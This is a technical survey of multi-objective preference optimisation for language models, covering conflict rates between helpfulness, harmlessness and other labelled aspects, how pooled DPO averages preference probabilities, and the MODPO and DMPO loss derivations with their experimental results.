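Some conflicts are real trade-offs, like the one over lock-picking instructions. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, instructions for making methamphetamine. Such cases are common in BeaverTails because its prompts were chosen to provoke them, so its conflict rate is a poor guide to how often preferences conflict on everyday requests.

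How often preferences disagree also depends on how the aspects are defined. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response gets the top score for correctness only if it completes the task and leaves out no necessary detail, which could also describe a helpful response. If HelpSteer's contractors understood correctness this way, it isn't surprising that correctness and helpfulness conflict on only 2.7% of pairs.

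Other conflicts come from labelling mistakes. Suppose crowdworkers judge every pair independently and are equally likely to be right on each one. The agreement rates in BeaverTails would then imply that they pick the more helpful response about 75% of the time and the more harmless one about 73% of the time. With one label per aspect, the labels would conflict on 38% of pairs even if the same response were always better on both aspects. If the aspects truly conflicted on every pair, the labels would conflict on only 62%. These mistakes pull the measured conflict rate towards 50%, so a measured rate of 53.83% would correspond to a true rate of about two thirds.

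This is only a rough guide, because some pairs are harder than others and the same crowdworker ranks responses on both aspects. A person who likes a response may rate it highly on everything, which hides conflicts. Something like this may have happened in HelpSteer, where helpfulness and correctness conflict on only 2.7% of pairs. If each label were wrong just 5% of the time, independently of the others, mistakes alone would produce conflicts on 9.5% of pairs. The 2.7% figure may also be low because removing ties removes many of the close pairs on which people make mistakes.

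If a judge gives longer responses higher scores on both helpfulness and truthfulness, the two labels will often agree mostly because of length, which can hide conflicts between them. When one of the aspects is brevity, the same bias creates conflicts. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback follow length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do.

How often aspect-specific preferences disagree may depend on whether the annotator is a person or a model, but it is hard to say how much. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. These were overall comparisons, so they don't test the aspect scores. On reasoning questions, GPT-4 called fewer ties than the students did, and an expert who checked the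 answers got results closer to the students'. Similar errors in GPT-4's truthfulness scores would create conflicts between aspects that a more careful judge would not find.

Comparing HelpSteer with UltraFeedback can't settle the matter, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and aspects. A proper test would have people and a model score the same responses on the same aspects.

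## What does DPO learn when several criteria are pooled?

The simplest way to train on several aspects is to put all the labels into one dataset and run ordinary DPO. Each pair appears once for every aspect on which it has a label, and the loss treats a helpfulness label the same as a truthfulness label. DPO therefore fits the average of the aspects' preference probabilities. This average can rank the same responses in the opposite order from the average of the aspects' rewards.

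### Pooling is a form of loss weighting

A developer who wants to control the balance can compute one DPO loss per aspect and add them up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LW}}(\pi_\theta) = \sum_k w_k \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains the labels for aspect $k$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, use this method, loss weighting, as a baseline. Pooling is the same method with weights set by the number of labels. If 10,000 labels are about helpfulness and 5,000 about truthfulness, the average loss over the pool is two thirds of the helpfulness loss plus one third of the truthfulness loss. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the coefficient in such a sum can be either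 a sampling ratio or a loss weight. Since tied pairs have no label, pooling gives less weight to aspects with many ties.

Weighting an aspect's loss is different from weighting its reward. Doubling a loss doesn't move its minimum, so the weights matter only where the aspects compete. In Anthropic's dialogue data, for example, labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If no prompt appeared in both groups, a policy that could represent any distribution would fit each group separately and reach the same optimum for any positive weights. A real model uses the same parameters for both groups, so the weights have some effect, but the loss gives no simple rule for how much.

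### One conflicting pair

Suppose aspect 1 favours response A and aspect 2 favours response B, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to 1. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The loss on this pair is

$$\ell(m) = -w_1 \log \sigma(m) - w_2 \log \sigma(-m).$$

This is the same loss as for a pair on which a share $w_1$ of the labels favour A, so it is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of that share:

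$$m = \log \frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

With equal weights, the margin is 0, and the trained policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. If the reference model gave lock-picking instructions twice as often as it suggested a locksmith, the trained policy would too. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the margin is 0.85, and with 0.9 and 0.1 it is 2.2. With more than two aspects, $w_1$ becomes the total weight of the aspects that favour A, and $w_2$ the total for B.

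This result doesn't depend on how clearly each response wins, because the labels don't record that. If the aspects agree, there is no best margin, as with any pair whose labels are unanimous.

Li and colleagues write that the two losses on a conflicting pair are negatives of each other, but both losses are always positive. At a margin of 0 each is 0.69, and at a margin of 2 they are 0.13 and 2.13, so their average rises from 0.69 to 1.13. If the losses were negatives of each other, their equally weighted sum would be zero for every policy, and the pair would have no influence on training. Only the gradients oppose each other, and they are equal in size only at a margin of 0.

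Keeping a conflicting pair is therefore different from deleting it. With equal weights, the two gradients cancel at the start of training, but if similar pairs later push the margin up to 2, the conflicting pair pulls it back towards 0, its value under the reference model.

### Averaging probabilities instead of rewards

So far each aspect has had one fixed label per pair. Suppose instead that labels on aspect $k$ follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward gap of $\Delta_k$ between A and B. Labels on that aspect then favour A with probability $\sigma(\Delta_k)$. Loss weighting fits the weighted average of these probabilities, so the margin satisfies

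$$\sigma(m) = \sum_k w_k \, \sigma(\Delta_k).$$

The usual goal is to maximise a weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty, for which the margin should be $\sum_k w_k \Delta_k$. The table compares the two for equally weighted aspects.

| Reward gaps (A minus B) | Share of pooled labels for A | Margin under loss weighting | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.2 | 53.6% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
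| +4, +1 | 85.7% | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| +4, −1 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| +6, −2, −2 | 41.2% | −0.36 | +0.67 |

When the gaps are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line and the two methods agree. When the gaps are large, the methods can disagree because the function flattens out. A gap of 4 already gives A 98% of the labels on that aspect, so a larger gap can add at most another 2 percentage points. The second row shows that this happens even when the aspects agree.

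The ranking reverses in the last row, where A is far more truthful than B, but B is more helpful and follows instructions better. A has the higher average reward, but B ranks higher under loss weighting. Even an infinite advantage in truthfulness would raise A's share of the labels only to 41.3%, so B would still win.

With two equally weighted aspects, the margin on an isolated pair always has the same sign as the average gap, because the aspect with the larger gap also has the probability further from 50%. With unequal weights, the signs can differ. For example, with a weight of 0.4 on a gap of +4 and 0.6 on a gap of −2, the weighted average gap is +0.4, but the margin is −0.14.

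### The Borda count

When a dataset contains more than two responses to a prompt, each response has a single implicit reward that must serve in all its comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), describes the resulting compromise. They study "hidden context", which is anything that influences a label but isn't in the model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion behind the label.

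They prove that an ordinary reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response beats another response to the same prompt. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any function, and pairs chosen uniformly at random.

The proof uses the fact that, ignoring regularisation, the loss is lowest when each response's total predicted wins against the others equal its actual wins. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

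*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to DPO. The implicit reward ranks responses by how often they would beat a response drawn from the preference data. With only two responses, this is the same as comparing their shares of the pooled labels. The policy's probabilities may rank responses differently because they also depend on the reference model.

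A drawback of the Borda count is that the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user, and the arithmetic is the same for two equally weighted aspects:

| Response | Reward on aspect 1 | Reward on aspect 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

In the pooled labels, Q beats P 50.2% of the time, P beats R 57.5% of the time, and Q beats R 52.0% of the time. If P and Q are equally common in the data and R makes up 2% of the responses, DPO ranks Q above P. If R makes up 4%, DPO ranks P above Q, because P does better against R. More labels would not help, because the three rates don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The model requires the log-odds of Q beating P, P beating R, and R beating Q to sum to zero, but here they sum to 0.23.

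Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using rewards estimated from different groups' answers. Changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

*Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), analyzes the worst case. If each user's rewards lie between 0 and a large number $G$, no method using one anonymous comparison per user can guarantee more than about $2/G$ of the best possible average reward. RLHF and DPO can fall to about half that, even without a limit on the KL divergence. With a limit, their shortfall can grow exponentially with $G$. However, the exponential example relies on data whose responses are distributed very differently from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the shortfall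 can be when the two distributions match.

### Is the average reward the right target?

These results count against pooling only if a developer wants to maximise average reward. Shirali and colleagues argue for this target because preference data determines each user type's rewards only up to an added constant. If a rule judges each response by its worst aspect, adding 10 to every reward on one aspect could change which response it picks, even though all the preferences would stay the same. A weighted sum would still rank the responses in the same order. The argument doesn't rule out the Borda count, which is also unaffected by such shifts, so the main objection to that method is that it depends on which other responses are in the data.

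There are also reasons to limit the influence of large gaps. A large gap reflects agreement among labellers, not the importance of the aspect. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Average reward favours the two extremes equally, while DPO narrowly favours medium length. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but a developer who has to serve all three groups might accept that result.

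Some methods average preferences on purpose. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each aspect its own probability distribution over several candidate responses and trains the policy towards the weighted mixture. The method's average score over six benchmarks was 1 to 5 points higher than DPO's for each of the four models tested. But it also replaces pairs with lists, and the benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so the scores don't show whether it balances the aspects well.

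The limit on large gaps is harder to defend for safety. Even if almost all labellers judge a response dangerous, their verdict counts for no more than the weight given to safety, and milder advantages on other aspects can outweigh it.

### Can the labels reveal the average reward?

Pooled labels are not enough to determine which response is better on average. In the example above, 41.2% of the labels favoured A, and the reward gaps were +6, −2 and −2, so A was better on average. Three gaps of −0.36 would produce the same 41.2%, but A would be worse. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. both prove general versions of this.

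Aspect-specific data contains more information, because it records the criterion for each label. Loss weighting uses that information only to choose the weight. Shirali and colleagues show that a different loss can recover the average if every user type labels every pair. The same works for equally weighted aspects, provided that the labels are independent given the rewards. The odds that all $n$ labels favour A, compared with all favouring B, are then

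$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)} = \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k\right).$$

With gaps of +4 and −1, both labels favour A 26.4% of the time and both favour B 1.3% of the time. When the labels agree, the odds that they favour A are therefore about 20 to 1, or $e^3$. Dividing the exponent by 2, the number of aspects, gives the correct average gap of 1.5. DPO can therefore learn the average gap if we keep only the unanimous pairs and multiply the implicit-reward margin in the loss by the number of aspects, $n$.

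This would discard 72% of the labelled pairs in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, discarding pairs is unavoidable for any loss that recovers the optimal policy and depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Zhou and colleagues' method, MODPO, has a correction term that adds separately estimated rewards, so its loss does not depend on those probabilities alone.

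In a test with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data for three imaginary user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. After DPO on the pooled labels, the implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs. The loss for unanimous pairs raised this to 71.7%. The corresponding figures for explicit reward models were 89.6% and 93.9%, so using an implicit reward lowered agreement more than pooling did. The researchers redrew each pair's three simulated labels until they agreed, so the loss for unanimous pairs discarded no data, an advantage it would lack in practice.

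### What happens in trained models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on real labels by training reward models on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, the harmlessness half, and both together. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into responding harmfully.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
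|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against harm. The models were explicit reward models, not DPO policies, and no pair in the data was labelled for both criteria. The result therefore reflects how the models generalised from one group of pairs to the other, and the formula for a single conflicting pair doesn't apply directly.

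Zhou and colleagues compared trained policies, using two existing reward models to label the BeaverTails data and to evaluate the results. MODPO achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than loss weighting at both $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Zhou and colleagues suggest that loss weighting may be harder to train because it learns from two noisy sets of labels at once. Another explanation is mathematical, since loss weighting would reach a different optimum from the weighted-reward objective even with perfect training.

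Pooling safety and helpfulness preferences can still improve both when the pairs are chosen well. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, chose the safe response with the highest reward score, and rejected the unsafe response with the lowest score (or the lowest-scoring safe one if all were safe). Training a Llama 3 model on a mixture of safety and helpfulness prompts raised its share of harmless responses from 46.7% to 99.5% and its helpfulness win rate from 50% to 54.4%. DPO for helpfulness alone raised the win rate to 68.3%, so much of the possible gain in helpfulness was lost with the mixture.

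### Changing the share of conflicting pairs

Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflict directly. They drew training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The aspects were helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer. They trained Alpaca-7B with MODPO and with DPO soups, which trains a separate DPO model for each aspect and averages their parameters. Existing reward models scored the responses on each aspect. They did not test loss weighting, although they use it to explain why conflict should be harmful.

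As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the Pareto fronts moved down on both datasets and with both methods. With 90% conflicting pairs, the DPO soups performed about as well as the model did before preference training. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the BeaverTails experiment with DPO soups on LLaMA-2-7B, which scored higher overall.

Helpfulness and harmlessness fell more than correctness and verbosity did. Li and colleagues suggest this is because helpfulness and harmlessness are more opposed by definition. The amount of data may also have contributed, since they had only 970 HelpSteer training pairs. Equally large sets with 0% and 90% conflict could therefore contain at most about 510 pairs each, which may be too few to show large differences.

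But less conflict also narrowed the range of trade-offs that a developer could reach by changing the weights. Li and colleagues suspect that restricting the conflict rate makes the data less varied. A simpler explanation is that only conflicting pairs show how helpfulness and harmlessness differ. Without them, the labels for the two aspects are identical, so DPO soups average two models trained on the same data, and loss weighting reduces to ordinary DPO whatever the weights.

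### Why DPO soups suffer too

Each model in a DPO soup trains on one aspect's labels, so it never gets conflicting labels for the same pair. The conflicting preferences cancel later, when the developer averages the models' parameters. If training has changed the parameters only slightly, the averaged model's margin on a pair is roughly the weighted average of the two models' margins. If one model has learned a margin of +3 on a conflicting pair and the other −3, the average with equal weights is 0, the same as under loss weighting. Averaging preserves a margin of +3 that both models have learned on a pair where the aspects agree. When 90% of pairs conflict, averaging therefore cancels much of what the two models have learned.

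This can't explain poor results at the ends of the front, where one aspect has all the weight and there is nothing to average. There, the problem is that training for one aspect can make the model worse on the other. Huang and colleagues measured this with DPO on one aspect at a time:

| Training | Harmless responses | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
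| DPO for helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |

Each model improved on the aspect it was trained on and did worse than the starting model on the other. This effect should be stronger when more pairs conflict, because the response labeled as more helpful is then usually also the more harmful one.

The choice of pairs may matter as much as the contradictory labels. In the set without conflict, every chosen response is better on both aspects, so a model can learn to improve both at once. In the set with 90% conflict, this is true of only one pair in ten. Even a method with an ideal loss would probably do worse on that set, so the falling fronts don't prove that contradictory labels disrupt training. Training on only the agreeing tenth of the 90% set would help separate the two explanations. If the results were just as poor, the likely cause would be too few examples of responses that are better on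 both aspects, but if they improved, the conflicting pairs would be doing harm.

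## How can the other criteria be built into the DPO loss?

On a pair with reward gaps of +4 and −1, loss weighting gives a margin of 0.51, although the average gap is 1.5. This happens because each aspect's loss treats the policy's implicit reward as the reward for that aspect alone, when it should be a weighted sum of the rewards for all aspects. Zhou and colleagues fix this with Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which trains on the labels for one aspect and uses reward models to account for the others inside the loss.

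### Deriving MODPO

The formula for the optimal policy holds for any reward, so it also holds for a weighted sum of rewards $r_j$ with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. Rearranging it as before gives

$$\sum_j w_j \, r_j(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody has labels for the weighted sum, only for single aspects. So we pick one aspect $k$ that has labels, move the other aspects to the right-hand side, and divide by $w_k$:

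$$r_k(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{w_k} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\beta}{w_k} \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{w_k} \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \, r_j(x, y).$$

The labels on aspect $k$ follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r_k$. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one cancels $Z(x)$, exactly as in DPO. The other aspects' rewards don't cancel, and their true values are unknown, so MODPO replaces them with estimates $\hat r_j$ from reward models. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, the loss is

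$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{m_\theta}{w_k} - c\right)\right], \qquad c = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{w_j}{w_k}\big(\hat r_j(x, y_w) - \hat r_j(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the implicit-reward margin. It already contains a factor of $\beta$, so the loss in effect multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta / w_k$. The number $c$ is the correction term, which Zhou and colleagues call the "margin", though it is different from the implicit-reward margin. If aspect $k$ has all the weight, $c$ is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

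Subtracting $c$ doesn't restrict what the policy can learn. Zhou and colleagues extend DPO's Theorem 1 by showing that, for any function $g(x, y)$, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - g$. To prove it, they apply the original theorem to $r + g$ and then subtract $g$ from both sides.

Park and colleagues' length penalty has the same structure. It treats brevity as another aspect with a known reward of $-\alpha$ per token, so it needs no reward model.

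The developer first trains or downloads a reward model for each of the other aspects. The responses are fixed, so each reward model scores them only once, and the scores can be reused for every choice of weights. The developer then trains the policy on the labels for aspect $k$, which takes two more lines of code than DPO.

The first stage can also use DPO. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on harmlessness labels alone, then used its implicit reward in the correction term while training on helpfulness labels. They also used the harmlessness policy as the model for a helpfulness weight of 0, where the MODPO loss would require dividing by zero. They tried using an explicit reward model and swapping the roles of the two aspects, but no version was consistently better.

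### Does it reach the right margin?

For responses A and B, let $\Delta_k$ be the reward gap on aspect $k$, A minus B. With enough labels, the loss is lowest when the expression inside the logistic function equals the log-odds of the labels, which are $\Delta_k$. If the reward models are accurate, solving for the margin gives

$$m = w_k \Delta_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \Delta_j,$$

which is the weighted average of the gaps. For gaps of +4 and −1 with equal weights, the result is the same whichever aspect supplies the labels:

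| Aspect with labels | Log-odds of the labels | Correction term | Condition for the lowest loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | $2m + 1 = 4$ | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | $2m - 4 = -1$ | 1.5 |

MODPO also restores the correct ranking in the example with gaps of +6, −2 and −2. With labels from the first aspect, the condition is $3m + 4 = 6$. This gives a margin of 0.67, compared with −0.36 under loss weighting, so A ranks higher.

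MODPO optimizes the same objective as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards, so both have the same optimum if five assumptions hold. Four are the assumptions that DPO needs, and the fifth is that the reward models give the correct differences in reward between responses for the other aspects.

### DMPO is the case of equal weights

Zhang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same loss from a different starting point. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2026), a revised version of *Beyond Single*, gives the full derivation. The method is Direct Multi-Preference Optimization (DMPO), although the revised text mostly calls it "direct fine-grained preference optimization".

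DMPO maximises the plain average of $n$ rewards minus the KL penalty. Solving for the optimal policy and isolating the reward for aspect $k$ gives

$$r_k(x, y) = n\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + n\beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{j \neq k} r_j(x, y),$$

and the loss for a pair with a label on aspect $k$ is therefore

$$-\log \sigma\left(n \, m_\theta - \sum_{j \neq k}\big(r_j(x, y_w) - r_j(x, y_l)\big)\right).$$

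Setting every weight in MODPO to $1/n$ produces the same formula, because $1/w_k$ is then $n$ and every ratio $w_j/w_k$ is 1.

Zhang and colleagues write the last term with a plus sign and call it the "preference divergence". It is the correction term multiplied by −1, so a positive preference divergence means that the other aspects, taken together, favour the rejected response. (Some of the proofs in their appendix use the opposite sign.)

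MODPO trains on the labels for one aspect, while DMPO trains on the labels for all of them. Both correct each pair for the aspects its label leaves out, so MODPO needs $n - 1$ reward models and DMPO needs $n$. If the reward models are accurate, DMPO's extra labels don't change the optimum, because each aspect's labels lead to the same margin, but with inaccurate reward models the two methods can give different results even with equal weights.

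### What the correction does to each pair

The loss subtracts the other aspects' rewards, even though the aim is to increase them, because the expression inside the logistic function has to predict the labels for aspect $k$ alone. If the other aspects also favour the chosen response, the policy should prefer it by more than aspect $k$ can account for, and the subtraction removes the excess. The policy's margin between the two responses must then grow larger before the loss becomes small.

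The same thing appears in the gradient, where each pair has weight $\sigma(c - m_\theta/w_k)$. The margin is zero before the first step, so the weight starts at $\sigma(c)$.

| The other aspects | Correction term | Weight in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the chosen response by 2 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Favour neither response (as in DPO) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Favour the rejected response by 2 | −2 | 0.12 |

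Training therefore starts by learning mostly from pairs on which the aspects agree. As the margin on such a pair grows, its weight falls.

However, the correction never reverses an update. Even if the other aspects strongly favour the rejected response, each step on the pair still makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, but by a smaller amount. Suppose the reward gap between responses A and B is +1 on the labelled aspect and −4 on the other, and the two aspects count equally. The correct margin is then −1.5, so the model should prefer B. About 73% of the labels favour A, and each has a weight of 0.018 in the first step. The other 27% favour B, and each has a weight of 0.982. The labels favouring B therefore have about 20 times as much total influence, and the margin moves towards B.

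If this pair had only one label, that label would probably favour A. Nothing in the pair itself would then move the margin towards B, and the margin would keep rising slowly. MODPO can still learn the right ranking, but only if similar pairs have labels that favour the other side. This is the same problem of unanimous labels, and the correction doesn't remove it.

### MODPO in practice

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF, which uses PPO to maximise the same weighted sum of rewards. In the safety experiments, they used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and started from a version of Alpaca-7B, the model that generated the responses. They trained a separate policy for each weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and evaluated the policies after every tenth of a pass through the data.

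In the synthetic test, two existing reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the true rewards were known. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's at both $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning to achieve because a policy can score highly by refusing to answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods had similar KL divergence from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's lead was larger, but it also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

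MODPO beat both DPO soups and loss weighting at both values of $\beta$. The plots leave out results that were not on any front, so they show only each method's best results.

The second test used the human labels in BeaverTails. GPT-4 compared the responses with the starting model's on harmlessness. GPT-3.5 compared them on helpfulness, because judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had the better front. There was no human evaluation.

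Zhou and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They combined people's overall preferences with one of three specific aspects: relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. Public reward models for these aspects already existed, so MODPO could skip the first stage. It consistently did better than reinforcement learning at a similar KL divergence, most clearly for relevance and accuracy. The reward models for these two aspects give only +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, which may make reinforcement learning noisier.

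This result is weaker evidence than the synthetic test because the same reward models helped train the policies and then evaluated them. Some policies with a high weight on accuracy or completeness learned to copy whole passages from the source, which avoids mistakes and omissions but may not be what a reader wants.

Copying also affected a test with three aspects. Because copying improved both accuracy and completeness, Zhou and colleagues replaced completeness with overall preference in a second version of the test. MODPO also had the better front in this version.

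The first version had no preference labels, only scores for relevance, accuracy and completeness. MODPO can handle this by attaching random labels to the pairs. Random labels favour each response half the time, so the implied reward gap is zero and the correction term alone determines the best margin.

MODPO's clearest advantage is cost:

| Task | MODPO, GPU-hours per policy | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours per policy |
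|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Answering questions | 9.4 | 34.0 |

The saving matters more with several criteria than with one, because each set of weights needs its own training run. In another comparison, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) found that MODPO performed slightly better than a method that combines separately trained policies while they generate text. That method is more convenient, however, because it needs no new training for each set of weights.

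### Can one policy improve on two aspects at once?

A correct loss doesn't guarantee that a policy can improve on every aspect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MODPO's front moved down as the share of conflicting pairs rose. Tsoi and Dönmez asked if a developer can predict before training whether two aspects will improve together.

They tested two predictors. The first was the conflict rate in the data. The second was the correlation between the two aspects' scores on the reference model's own answers. To calculate it, they had the reference model answer each evaluation prompt and scored the answers on both aspects with the reward model ArmoRM. A high correlation means that the reference model's more helpful answers also tend to be, say, more truthful.

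They then trained MODPO policies with weights on helpfulness between 0.1 and 0.9, using Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback. The labels always came from helpfulness, and the second aspect entered through the correction term. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer responses and once towards shorter ones, changing only the sign of the correction. ArmoRM scored the responses to 400 new prompts.

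| Dataset | Second aspect | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both aspects improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | All 5 |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | All 5 |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | Verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer | Concision | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
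| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

The counts in the last column seem to leave out very small gains. With complexity, for example, the average helpfulness score was slightly above the reference model's at all five weights.

Both predictors worked well on HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight. Concision, which had by far the highest conflict rate, traded off clearly against helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the average response shrank from 202 words to 41, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.621 to 0.573. With a weight of 0.8, the helpfulness score rose to 0.696, but the responses were slightly longer than the reference model's.

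The results for correctness also depended on which pairs Tsoi and Dönmez kept. When they left out pairs longer than 512 tokens, helpfulness improved only at weights up to 0.4.

On UltraFeedback, both predictors seemed to fail. The correlations were high and the conflict rates moderate, yet every policy scored below the reference model on the second aspect. A real conflict between two aspects should lower the score on one and raise it on the other. But when the second aspect was honesty, both honesty and helpfulness fell at every weight, which suggests a problem other than conflict.

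Tsoi and Dönmez traced it to long, repetitive text. The UltraFeedback policies' responses averaged up to 972 words, compared with 234 for the reference model, and in the worst cases over 95% of responses repeated some sequence of four tokens. Tsoi and Dönmez had generated these responses by always choosing the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. They then generated new responses from the same policies with a repetition penalty. On UltraFeedback, the average length fell by 59% and both scores rose by more than 0.1. On HelpSteer, responses also became much shorter, but the average scores hardly changed.

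The next table gives the UltraFeedback scores on the second aspect before and after this change. The ranges cover all the weights they tested.

| Second aspect | Reference model | MODPO policies | Reference model, repetition limited | MODPO policies, repetition limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.515 | 0.395–0.437 | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Honesty | 0.532 | 0.392–0.424 | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
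| Truthfulness | 0.602 | 0.419–0.507 | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

With repetition limited, every policy scored higher than the reference model on helpfulness (at least 0.543, compared with 0.442). Instruction-following and honesty now also improved, though the gains in honesty are under 0.02 and could be noise. Truthfulness still got worse at every weight. Of these three aspects, truthfulness had the highest conflict rate with helpfulness and the lowest correlation, so the predictors were more useful on UltraFeedback than they first appeared.

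This doesn't prove that the first set of scores was wrong. Generating new responses changes their wording and content as well as their length, and ArmoRM scored both sets. ArmoRM's training data also included HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each policy only once, and the UltraFeedback policies trained on at most 3,200 pairs, about 1% of those available, after the reference model's fine-tuning. An independent judge would have to confirm that the shorter responses are better.

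Repetition also affected how the weights seemed to work. In the correctness experiment, helpfulness was highest, at 0.702, when its weight was 0.1, and it fell to 0.668 as the weight rose to 0.8. With repetition limited, the scores stayed between 0.665 and 0.681 and the pattern mostly disappeared. This is expected because the two aspects agree on 97% of pairs, so changing the weights hardly changes which response is better.

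### The reward models return

DPO was attractive mainly because it needed no reward model. MODPO and DMPO bring reward models back, but only to score responses already in the dataset. The policy therefore can't search for new text that they score too highly, as it can in reinforcement learning. The extra compute is modest. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on UltraFeedback, DMPO took 42.1 GPU-hours, including the reward models, compared with 33.6 for ordinary DPO.

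Accuracy is a bigger concern. An error in a reward model's estimate of the gap on aspect $j$ shifts the best margin by $w_j$ times that error. In the example with gaps of +4 and −1, an estimate of 0 instead of −1 would raise the margin from 1.5 to 2. Errors are more likely if each pair has a label on only one aspect, as in the data of Zhang and colleagues, because each reward model must then score pairs that nobody has labelled for its aspect.

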